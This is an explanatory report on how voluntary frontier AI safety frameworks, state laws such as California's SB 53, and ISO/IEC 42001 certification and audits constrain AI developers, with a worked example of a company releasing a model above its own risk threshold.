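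Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed this kind of policy in 2023. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of the remaining companies as having no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices.

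By mid-2026 there was little sign that the lagging companies were catching up. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, reported that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework. It recommended that Mistral publish a full one. The index did not cover most of the other companies on METR's list.

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to do more than publish a framework. They also promised to set thresholds and to hold back a model that exceeded them. METR found that nine of the 12 frameworks contained capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that would require stronger safeguards. Nine also contained conditions for halting deployment. Cohere's and Nvidia's frameworks had neither, although both companies had signed the commitments, Nvidia after the summit.

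The frameworks that did include these elements often left the company room to decide later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, 2025) scored the same 12 documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, so an outsider could hardly tell whether the company had kept its word.

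Even a fairly careful company would get low scores, because the nuclear and aviation industries have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice on each criterion from the other frameworks. Much of the weakness was therefore in commitments that at least one competitor had already made.

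A few companies voluntarily promised outside checks. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, committed to annual external audits of whether it followed its framework. Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year but, as in an ISO 14001 audit, limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

### How companies changed their frameworks

Companies have often revised their frameworks. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the second in October 2024 and the third in February 2026. METR's *Published company policies* lists four updates to the third version. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes this fast, and the Seoul text allows for it.

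The direction of the changes matters more than their number, and it has been mixed. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger levels the companies had set. Some of the pledges now depend on what competitors do.

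Such a condition is defensible, because the public may be no safer if one careful company stops while its less careful competitors continue. But it removes most of the pledge's value as a restraint, because each company can point to another that has not stopped. The Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy a model with unacceptable risks contains no exception for competition.

Stelling and colleagues had already found that some commitments became weaker or less specific between versions without clear justification. Companies did not always provide a list of changes and the reasons for them, so outsiders had trouble telling whether a change was a sensible update or a retreat from the commitment.

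Disputes also arise over what a framework means while it is in force. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a case in which critics questioned whether OpenAI had applied the safeguards its framework required for a new model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act independently over long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, read the same text and found no ambiguity. No independent body could settle the question before the model's release. An outside auditor would have had to decide whether to record a nonconformity or accept OpenAI's reading.

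### When the law backs voluntary guidance

California now requires the largest developers to do part of what they promised in Seoul. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 (Clifford Chance, *SB 53*, 2025) and took effect in January 2026. Developers must publish a framework if they train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

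Such a company must write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework that covers both the release of its models and its internal use of them. The company may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

The framework must also describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. This requirement is light, because describing how one uses standards is easier than following them, but it could make guidance easier to study. For example, researchers could count how many large developers claim to use the NIST framework and check whether the rest of each developer's document supports the claim.

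The duty to comply has more force, because it turns a company's own promises into requirements. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A single fine would be at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered. Delaying a major model could easily cost a company more than the fine, so damage to its reputation may be the stronger deterrent.

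A company can also lower its risk of a fine by promising less. A broken promise to "consider" pausing is much harder to prove than a broken promise to pause at a stated threshold. SB 53 may therefore encourage longer but vaguer frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found changes that fit this pattern: companies added detail while weakening their pledges to pause. Competition could explain the weaker pledges just as well, and the timing alone is not enough to tell which mattered more.

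Outside audits were the most contested part of the bill. Legislators added a third-party evaluation requirement in July 2025 and then removed it. The final law requires companies only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes the same approach. Illinois made third-party evaluation compulsory in SB 315 in 2026. All three states had enacted their laws by October 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The federal government has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so companies cannot be sure that all three will last. Separately, six developers agreed to hire outside auditors under a White House accord in September 2026.

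*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), defends California's design as a way to learn. Companies know most about their own models, so the law lets them choose their methods and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the power to check it. Singer and colleagues add that California still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, without which the state would be relying largely on trust.

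Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that a hacking incident involving OpenAI's models fell outside SB 53. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was already investigating OpenAI over an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and sent OpenAI a subpoena in September 2026. He sued in November, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The court has not yet ruled on the allegation.

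A law can also reward companies for following guidance. Colorado's original AI Act recognised both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, a set of facts that protects a defendant from liability even if the accusation is otherwise correct. This defence gives a company a reason to follow the guidance and keep evidence that it did. But legislators can withdraw the reward, so companies can't rely on it for long-term planning. Colorado repealed and replaced the act in 2026.

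The NIST framework and the ISO standard would probably help a defendant in different ways. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could show the court an auditor's finding, although the court might still ask what the audit covered. A company that followed the NIST framework would have to prove that from its own records, because no official body has checked. The court would then do some of an auditor's work, but only after someone had complained of harm.

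### Did public promises move the laggards?

The best evidence that voluntary commitments changed what developers did is the spread of safety frameworks. METR's first survey, in August 2024, covered three frameworks. By the end of 2025 there were 12, and companies had announced more than half of them that year, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The deadline companies had accepted in Seoul fell in February 2025. Companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which were not among the first three, now had a public document that employees, journalists and competitors could hold them to.

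The commitments probably led at least some companies to publish their frameworks earlier than they otherwise would have. Signatories had promised to publish by a set date, and many of the frameworks appeared in the year of the deadline. But the companies also faced legal pressure, since European duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 and California's law was soon to follow. Comparing signatories with non-signatories is also inconclusive. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are not listed as signatories, had no published framework in mid-2026, but neither did Z.ai, which had signed.

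The opposing view is that companies kept only the promises that cost them little. Every company in Wang and colleagues' study reported what its models could do, which also serves as advertising. Few could show that they protected their model weights, which takes expensive security work. Members of the UN Global Compact similarly added policies and programmes while the problems that were expensive to fix got worse.

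But cost explains only part of the pattern. A large technology company can cheaply run a small reward scheme for vulnerability reports, yet half the signatories showed no sign of one. The poor score for security also partly reflects secrecy. The retreat from pause pledges is stronger evidence for the cynical view, because a developer that pauses could lose its lead over competitors, and four of the leading companies loosened their pledges within about two years of the Seoul summit.

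Public commitments seem to have changed what companies write down and publish, but there is much less evidence that they changed expensive decisions about training and releasing models. Better-designed commitments would make their effects easier to judge. Wang and colleagues recommend precise wording, commitments suited to each company's role, and a public report six months after signing on what the company has done. It would help even more if companies stated their existing practices on the day they signed, because researchers could then tell which practices were new.

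## ISO/IEC 42001: what it requires and what auditors check

ISO/IEC 42001 is a certifiable standard for how an organisation manages AI. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. To be certified, a company must let an outside auditor check whether it follows its own AI policies, which the White House and Seoul commitments did not require. But the company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

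The standard, ISO's *Information technology* (2023), is 51 pages long and applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI. A hospital that buys a scheduling tool and a laboratory that trains frontier models therefore work from the same requirements.

### Clauses 4 to 10

The first three clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 cover its purpose, references and definitions, and clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) breaks clauses 4 to 10 down into 159 obligations, each with its own audit question.

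Clause 4 requires the company to determine which laws and other outside pressures affect its AI, who has a stake in that AI, and which of their demands the company will address. The company must also determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, and it may conclude that it is not. It must then decide and write down the scope of its management system, meaning the activities to which the rest of the standard will apply.

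Clause 5 requires top management to issue an AI policy, provide resources, and assign responsibility for keeping the AI management system in line with the standard and for reporting on its performance. The policy must commit the company to meeting applicable requirements and continually improving the management system. If the system covers only part of a company, "top management" means whoever runs that part, so the chief executive of a large AI developer may not have to be involved.

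Clause 6, on planning, contains the rules on risk and is the most important for safety. Clause 7 covers staff and documents. IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* explains that the company must, for example, ensure its staff are competent and keep evidence of this. Clause 8 requires the company to carry out the assessments it planned under clause 6, so a written procedure isn't enough if nobody follows it. Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and regular management reviews. Clause 10 requires the company to correct faults, deal with their causes and keep improving.

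A company that already holds other ISO certificates will find much of this familiar. *TVS Sidekick* (Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the logistics firm TVS Supply Chain Solutions compared the standard's clauses with the systems it already ran for information security, quality and other matters. It decided to concentrate on AI risks, monitoring and continual improvement. For its AI assistant, it first measured the number of messages and users, response time and session length. These figures show how much staff use the assistant but not whether its answers are safe, though the firm saw them as a starting point for safety measures. Clause 9 lets each company decide what to measure, so an AI developer could also start with figures like these.

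### Assessing risks and impacts

Clause 6 requires a company to:

1. set risk criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones
2. identify its AI risks and assess their possible consequences and, where applicable, their realistic likelihood
3. compare the results with its criteria and decide which risks to deal with first
4. choose how to treat the risks and which safeguards this requires
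5. have designated managers approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

The standard gives no figure for how much risk is too much, but it places some limits on how a company decides. The company must assess consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. Its method must be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated. A developer that gave one model a hard test and the next an easy one would struggle to meet that requirement.

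The standard requires a separate impact assessment of what an AI system could do to individuals, groups and societies. The assessment must cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. For example, a company that makes a voice-cloning tool for audiobooks would also have to consider criminals using it to impersonate people's relatives on the phone.

Two guidance standards explain how to do this work. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) sets out a method for assessing how a single AI system affects people, society and the environment. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that this standard is not certifiable. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) adapts ISO's general advice on risk management to AI, according to Dhiman. To be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a developer needs a process for impact assessment, but it doesn't have to follow the advice in ISO/IEC 42005 on how to design one.

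### Annex A and the Statement of Applicability

In the standard, a "control" is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a test before release or a rule about who may use a model. Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups. The table is based on NIST's published comparison of its own framework with the final draft of the standard.

| Subject | Number of controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
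| Policies | 3 | Reviewing the AI policy |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Assigning roles and responsibilities |
| Resources | 5 | Documenting data, tools and computing power |
| Impacts | 4 | Assessing effects on society |
| Life cycle of the AI system | 9 | Testing the system and logging events |
| Data | 5 | Recording where data came from |
| Information for outsiders | 4 | Communicating incidents |
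| Use | 3 | Defining the system's intended use |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Allocating responsibilities |

A company doesn't have to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A. It works out which controls it needs, checks the annex for any it has missed, and adds its own if necessary. It then lists its choices in a Statement of Applicability, with a reason for including or excluding each control. For example, a firm that only buys finished AI tools could leave out the controls on preparing training data.

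The standard lets a company exclude a control that its own risk assessment found unnecessary. Lenient risk criteria can therefore shorten the list of controls, and an auditor who checks the list against the risk assessment will find that the two agree. Annex B explains how to implement each control, but a company only has to consider this advice.

### The audit cycle

Certification starts with a document review. The auditor reads the scope, the AI policy, the risk procedures and the Statement of Applicability, and judges whether the company is ready for the main audit. In the main audit, the auditor checks whether the company's staff work as the documents describe. For an AI developer, the auditor might pick three recent releases and ask for the risk assessment, test results and approval for each.

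Under ISO's rules for certification bodies, a major nonconformity is a fault that threatens the management system's intended results. Several minor faults with the same requirement can together amount to a major one. A missing signed approval would probably be a minor fault if it affected one release out of 20, but a major one if it affected ten. Before issuing a certificate, the certification body must verify that the company has corrected every major fault, but it needs only an acceptable plan for correcting minor ones. If it cannot verify the corrections of major faults within six months, it must repeat the main audit. Auditors may point out opportunities for improvement but may not recommend specific solutions.

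Surve and colleagues show what such an audit might find. They wrote records for Meridian Robotics, a fictional maker of mobile robots, and graded the records against their 159 questions, using their own rules for which findings count as major.

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Conformity | 143 |
| Opportunity for improvement | 1 |
| Minor nonconformity | 8 |
| Major nonconformity | 7 |

If a certification body agreed with these grades, Meridian would have to correct seven major faults before it could be certified, even though it met about nine-tenths of the requirements. Among other weaknesses, it did not monitor how its AI models performed in service. Getting certified could therefore force a company like Meridian to make real changes.

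Meridian met many of the requirements only weakly. Surve and colleagues scored how well the company monitored, improved and coordinated each practice. Of the 143 conforming answers, 34% reached their highest category, and other reasonable cut-offs gave between 22% and 46%. The percentages are not evidence about real companies, but they illustrate that a company can conform to a requirement without doing the work well. Most of the questions were about management. Surve and colleagues assigned 127 of the 159 to the company's governance and 32 to particular parts of the robots and their operation, such as sensors or human supervision.

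An audit depends heavily on access to internal records. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then pulled over with the person still underneath. Surve and colleagues tried to answer the same 159 questions from the public record of the accident and could answer only 51, despite several official investigations. Fifty of the 51 answers were nonconformities, which is unsurprising because accident reports concentrate on what went wrong.

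A certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year, as Dhiman explains. Surveillance audits need not cover the whole management system, but renewal requires a fuller audit. A developer that releases a model every few months will make several release decisions between audits, so the auditor will usually see only the records of a decision, long after the model has reached customers.

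### What auditors need to know about AI

ISO's general rules for certification bodies cover every kind of management system and include none specific to AI. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets additional requirements for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). It includes competence criteria for their staff, which BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) links to the newness of the market. The Estonian standards body's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (EVS, 2025) lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency among the areas where AI presents unusual challenges. Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 when deciding whether to approve a certification body.

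Such knowledge can change what an auditor finds. For example, a model may do well on a test because its training data contained the answers. An auditor who knows this will ask how the developer kept the test questions out of the training data, while one who doesn't may only confirm that the results are on file.

ISO/IEC 42006 came out 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, the standard it supports, and the certification business was already under way by then. In November 2024, the assessment firm Schellman published *What Are the ISO 42001 Requirements?* (Sajewski, 2024), which explained what companies needed to do to get certified. The auditors who issued early certificates may have been competent, but buyers had no common AI standard by which to judge them.

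Competent auditors also still have an incentive to please the client, because the client chooses and pays the certification body. Plants chose and paid their auditors under Gujarat's old audit system, and qualified auditors filed false reports.

### A worked example: releasing a model above the threshold

A hypothetical developer sells a coding assistant built on its own frontier model. Under its risk criteria, a model is unacceptably dangerous if it completes more than 10 of 50 simulated break-ins to company networks without human help. The latest model completes 14.

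The head of product reviews the result and writes a two-page justification, arguing that real break-ins would be harder because nobody was defending the simulated networks. The head of product also promises that the company will monitor customers' accounts for signs of hacking, and accepts the remaining risk in writing. The developer releases the model on schedule. The table compares the developer's records with the main requirements.

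| Requirement | What the developer can produce | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (4.3) | A statement that covers the coding assistant | Yes |
| Risk criteria (6.1.1) | The threshold of 10 out of 50 | Yes |
| Risk assessment (6.1.2) | The result of 14, compared with the threshold | Yes |
| Risk treatment (6.1.3) | A monitoring plan and a signed acceptance of the remaining risk | Yes |
| Impact assessment (6.1.4) | A report that considers use by criminals | Yes |
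| Testing (control A.6.2.4) | A written test method and schedule | Yes |
| Deployment (control A.6.2.5) | A deployment plan | Depends on its wording |

The deployment control is the most likely to cause trouble. It calls for a documented plan and for "appropriate requirements" to be met before deployment, according to Aviso Consultancy's *AI system deployment*. The audit finding can therefore depend on how the developer words its own plan. Suppose the plan says that a model must score 10 or less, and the developer deploys one that scores higher. The auditor can record a nonconformity. But if the plan adds "unless the head of product approves an exception", and the head of product approved one, the developer has followed its plan.

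Even if an auditor recorded a nonconformity, the fault might happen again. The developer would have to address its cause, and the easiest way would be to add the exception to the plan. An auditor might reject this as a correction on paper only, but the standard does not clearly forbid it.

The auditor would be on firmer ground if the records were incomplete or untrue. An objection would be justified if, for example:

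- the head of product signed after the release, or had no authority to accept the risk
- the company had not switched on the account monitoring it promised
- the impact assessment left out criminals, who are an obvious source of misuse
- the test records were missing, or the company could not show that the testers were competent
- the AI policy said the company would never release a model above its threshold.

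The auditor could also question the test. If the 50 break-ins were much easier than those used for the previous model, the results would not be comparable. If they were a poor measure of hacking ability, the results might not be valid. An auditor with the right expertise could raise many objections based on the words "comparable" and "valid", but one without it would probably accept the test as it stood.

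The auditor could not object to a threshold of 10 merely because it was too high, since the standard sets no maximum. The auditor would also find it hard to challenge a weak argument about undefended networks if the right person had approved it. The standard does not require the auditor to test the model independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes a certificate as evidence that an organization has a documented, audited process for handling AI risks, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair.

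On this point the NIST framework is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001, although it is only guidance. ISO/IEC 42001 requires only that a designated manager accept the risk, whereas NIST describes a system as ready for deployment when its remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance" of the organisation. A developer following NIST's advice would therefore have to show that account monitoring had brought the risk back within its limit.

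### Models outside the scope

Suppose the developer also has a stronger model that only its own engineers use, and that this model completes 30 of the 50 break-ins. The scope statement covers "the development and provision of the coding assistant", so the certified management system need not include the internal model. The auditor would have no reason to ask for its test results, even though someone could steal the model or an employee could misuse it.

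The developer could have included the internal model, since the standard applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that sell it. Clause 4.3 requires a company to consider outside pressures and the demands of interested parties when it sets its scope, but leaves the decision to the company. An auditor could ask whether the developer had considered both. The auditor would have stronger grounds for objecting to the model's exclusion if the product depended on it, for instance if the model wrote the software that monitors customers' accounts.

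Surve and colleagues gave their fictional robot maker, Meridian, a similar problem. Meridian left its communication network out of the scope, although the network carried its robots' stop commands. Surve and colleagues treated this as a weakness, which is easy to spot because the robots plainly need the network. A separate internal model is easier to leave out. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers' safety frameworks to cover internal use.

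### Should companies choose their own risk criteria?

The main criticism of the standard's approach to risk is that a company sets its own limit and can choose one that its next product will pass. A developer that expects its model to complete 14 break-ins could set the threshold at 15 without having to write a justification. Reyero Lobo and colleagues cite Laux and colleagues (2024) for the stricter view that AI standards in general should specify minimum testing, documentation and public reporting so that developers have less discretion.

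The usual reply is that no fixed limit would suit every kind of AI. A limit on hacking ability is irrelevant to a hospital's scheduling tool, and an error rate that is harmless in film recommendations could be deadly in reading X-rays. ISO takes this position in a note to the standard, saying that industries define risk differently and that each organisation should first adopt a view of risk suited to its context. The introduction also refers to balancing governance and innovation. Dhiman says this leaves the meaning of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or, in the European Union, the law.

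This argument is good against one set of limits for all AI, but much less convincing against limits for a narrow class of systems. A separate standard for frontier models could require tests for hacking ability without affecting hospitals. More detailed criteria for individual systems already exist. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts ISO/IEC 42001 with a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, for assessing an AI system's technical properties under six headings, including reliability, fairness, and safety and security. Setting the limits is harder, because experts may not agree on how much hacking ability is too much, and any fixed limit would soon be outdated.

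Defenders can also argue that written decisions make people accountable. A manager who has to sign a document accepting a score of 14 when the limit is 10 may hesitate, and cannot later claim ignorance. According to ISO, an organisation that conforms to the standard can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability. Darapaneni and colleagues add that a certified system can serve as evidence of due care in a negligence lawsuit. The records could also help the plaintiff if they show that the company knowingly exceeded its own limit.

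The records can have this effect only if someone outside the company sees them. The standard requires a company to make its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", and certification bodies have to keep most of what they learn about clients confidential. In the example, the auditor might be the only outsider to read the justification, unless harm led to a lawsuit or an official investigation. Fear of a lawsuit could lead a company to write vaguer justifications or choose a higher threshold.

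A standard could address much of this without setting a specific threshold. It could require frontier developers to set their own thresholds before testing, have the board rather than the head of product approve any exception, and publish the thresholds and exceptions. The invented developer could still have chosen 10 or 15, but its customers and competitors would have known that it released a model above its own limit.

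## What ISO/IEC 42001 certification has changed at AI developers

Several of the largest AI developers hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, mainly because business customers want evidence that someone has checked how their suppliers manage AI. There seems to be no independent study of whether certification changed any of these developers' safety practices. The companies report some changes, but much of what their auditors approved was in place before the audits began.

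### Who is certified, and for what

The table lists certificates that large developers have announced, with the scope as each company describes it.

| Company | Date | Certification body | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | November 2024 | Schellman | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |
| Google | December 2024 | Not named | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
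| Anthropic | January 2025 | Schellman | "Our AI management system", with no products listed |
| Microsoft | March 2025 | Mastermind | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, with Copilot Studio added later |
| Microsoft | July 2025 | Mastermind | Azure AI Foundry Models, including OpenAI models sold through Azure, and Security Copilot |
| OpenAI | By June 2026 | Not named | Consumer and business AI products and models |
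| IBM | Not given | Schellman | Granite language models |

Oracle has certificates too, including one for its cloud services for generative AI.

OpenAI's scope is the broadest, but customers can learn little about the certificate from OpenAI's public pages. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* doesn't give the certificate's date or name the certification body. The June date comes from StackPosture's *OpenAI* (2026), a page on an anonymous tracking site that recorded the certificate on OpenAI's trust portal on 10 June. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which products its security and privacy certificates cover, but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI describes the scope as covering its roles as a producer and provider of AI. It doesn't mention its role as a user, so the auditors may not have examined how OpenAI's staff use its models.

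Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists the cloud platform, the office software and the Gemini app as covered by Google's certificate, but not Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops the Gemini models. It is unclear how closely the auditors looked at the way the laboratory trains and tests those models.

Some companies claim more for the certificate than it can support. Google (2024) told customers that the certificate attests to the responsible development, deployment and maintenance of Gemini. EY CertifyPoint, which certified Google's quality management under ISO 9001, warns on that certificate that it gives no assurance about performance, because such audits rely on samples. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* describes the company's certificate more cautiously, as confirmation that AWS is taking steps to manage risks.

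It is harder to tell which large developers have no certificate. CEPA, a think tank, lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certified. Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list, but it is not a register, so some of them may hold certificates.

There is no reliable worldwide total of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives figures for 16 standards, including 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. ISO/IEC 42001 is not among the 16.

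Two certification bodies have been described as the first accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. CEPA reports that in January 2026 BSI became the first body accredited under the scheme run by the United Kingdom's accreditation service. Gauthier and Leist say in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that in 2024 Schellman became the first body recognised by ANAB, an American accreditation body. Both claims can be true because they concern different accreditation bodies. Schellman's accreditation came before BSI's British accreditation, but it may not have been the first in the world.

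Most of the dated certificates, including those of AWS and Anthropic, are also older than ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for their auditors.

### What customers want

CEPA argues that the certificate gives nervous corporate customers evidence that an outsider has examined how the developer manages AI, though it cannot guarantee accurate answers or prevent misuse. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video, told CEPA that standards had also given the company structure for managing AI risks, security and privacy.

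The developers advertise the certificate to customers in much the same way. Manfra (2024) wrote in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* that the certificate would support customers' own compliance efforts. AWS tells customers that its certificate doesn't make them certified but may make it easier for them to qualify for their own.

Audit firms also encourage demand for certification. A-LIGN's *Why ISO 42001 Is About to Become Table Stakes* reports that sales teams are getting more questions about AI from potential customers, and predicts that buyers will expect the certificate within two years. A-LIGN sells these audits, so the forecast also promotes its own business, but companies' purchasing rules give the forecast some support.

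The clearest example is Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), which requires every supplier of AI systems to provide independent assurance. The rule covers companies that develop large language models and those that install or run AI made by others. A supplier can either pay an assessor to check it against the AI section of Microsoft's requirements or submit an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Microsoft's purchasing software blocks new work for suppliers that have not met the requirements.

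A supplier can satisfy Microsoft with either an assessment or a certificate, so the contract is worth more to the supplier than the certificate is. If an assessment cost $30,000 and a certificate $60,000 (invented figures), a supplier that sells only to Microsoft would choose the assessment, however valuable the contract. If three customers each demanded a separate assessment but would all accept the same certificate, the assessments would cost $90,000 and certification would save the supplier $30,000. A certificate therefore becomes more attractive as more buyers recognise it, even if none insists on it.

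Schellman's *An Overview of Microsoft DPR, Its New AI Requirements* shows that one audit firm can profit from both Microsoft's supplier programme and ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Schellman is a preferred assessor for the programme and also issues the certificates. In both cases the supplier chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system.

Under Microsoft's rules, a certificate can also replace some of the buyer's own checks. Microsoft may ask suppliers for evidence outside the yearly cycle, but only if they don't have to provide an independent assessment. It can still order an extra assessment in special circumstances, for example to confirm that a supplier has fixed the cause of a data incident. The guide requires online software suppliers' security certificates to cover the service they sell to Microsoft. It has no similar requirement for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates,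 although reviewers may check their scope anyway. If they don't, a supplier could submit a certificate that doesn't cover the product it sells to Microsoft.

### What developers say has changed

Microsoft's account of its Copilot assistant is the closest thing to before-and-after evidence. Bell (2025), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*, announced the first certificate in March 2025, and Copilot passed again in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*, Microsoft made several changes to its reviews in between:

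- It added a structured method for identifying possible harms before release.
- It matched the level of senior oversight to how much impact an AI system or feature could have.
- It combined review steps and removed duplicated work.
- It extended the certified management system to a third product, Copilot Studio.

The new method for identifying harms could well catch problems that a less organised review would miss. Combining review steps might have removed only paperwork, as Microsoft suggests, or a useful second check as well. The account includes no figures on harmful answers or incidents that would help settle this.

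It is also doubtful that the auditors prompted these changes. The 2026 audit recorded no nonconformities or suggestions for improvement, apparently for the second time in a row. Microsoft had other reasons to revise its reviews that year, since it was adding Anthropic's models to Copilot and letting the assistant do more on its own.

Other developers also report clean audits. Patil, in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*, reports no findings in November 2025. Gauthier and Leist write that IBM completed certification in under three months with no nonconformities, which they attribute to the maturity of IBM's existing practices. An audit could have no findings because the company was well prepared or because the auditor was lenient, so readers can infer little from the number of findings alone. Microsoft makes both its certificate and the audit report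 available on its trust portal, which gives its customers more evidence for judging the result.

A company can also correct its faults before the audit, so certification could change a lot without producing any audit findings. Microsoft hired the consultancy EY to test Copilot's features against the standard before Mastermind certified them. EY's *How Microsoft 365 Copilot builds customer trust with responsible AI* says that EY examined how product teams assessed risks, how they tested for attempts to get around the safeguards, and whether alerts reached the staff on call. It calls the standard a "catalyst" for the work. But most of the practices it describes belonged to a programme that Microsoft had been building since 2016, and it doesn't identify any that began because of certification. EY is also a long-time adviser to Microsoft and is unlikely to publish a case study showing that its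 advice had no effect.

Google and Anthropic also had relevant practices before they were certified. Google Cloud published a comment from an assessor who found it "immediately apparent" that Google had worked on responsible AI for a long time. Anthropic (2025) presented its certificate as building on existing work, including its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published three months before ISO published the standard.

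Certification seems mostly to have confirmed practices these companies already had. It probably adds least in such cases, judging by the research on ISO 14001.

Academic research so far offers little evidence of what certification has changed. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies, published from January 2022 to March 2026, on who is accountable when applications of large language models cause harm. It found that researchers had mostly argued for accountability mechanisms rather than measuring their effects.

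### Do certified developers get better ratings?

Two independent ratings allow a rough comparison. The Future of Life Institute ranked nine developers on safety in mid-2026, using public data and information from the companies to assess six areas, such as current harms, safety frameworks and governance (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) used 100 indicators to score 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models.

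The table combines the safety ranks with transparency scores from AIgazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops*. "No" in the second column means only that CEPA did not list the company as certified.

| Developer | On CEPA's list | Safety rank, out of 9 | Transparency score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 1 | 46 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2 | 35 |
| Google | Yes | 3 | 41 |
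| IBM | Yes | Not rated | 95 |
| Amazon | Yes | Not rated | 39 |
| Meta | No | 4 | 31 |
| Alibaba | No | 5 or 6 | 26 |
| Z.ai | No | 5 or 6 | Not rated |
| xAI | No | 7 | 14 |
| DeepSeek | No | 8 | 32 |
| Mistral | No | 9 | 18 |

The institute rated three of the companies on CEPA's list, and they took the top three places for safety. If three of the nine rated companies had been certified at random, the probability of this result would have been 1 in 84, so chance is a poor explanation, provided that none of the other six holds a certificate. The top grades were still modest. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic's score as 2.66, a C+.

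The pattern for transparency is weaker. The five companies on CEPA's list average 51, and the other eight average 34. Without IBM, the average for listed companies falls to 40. Two smaller developers not on the list, Writer and AI21 Labs, scored 72 and 66, higher than every listed company except IBM.

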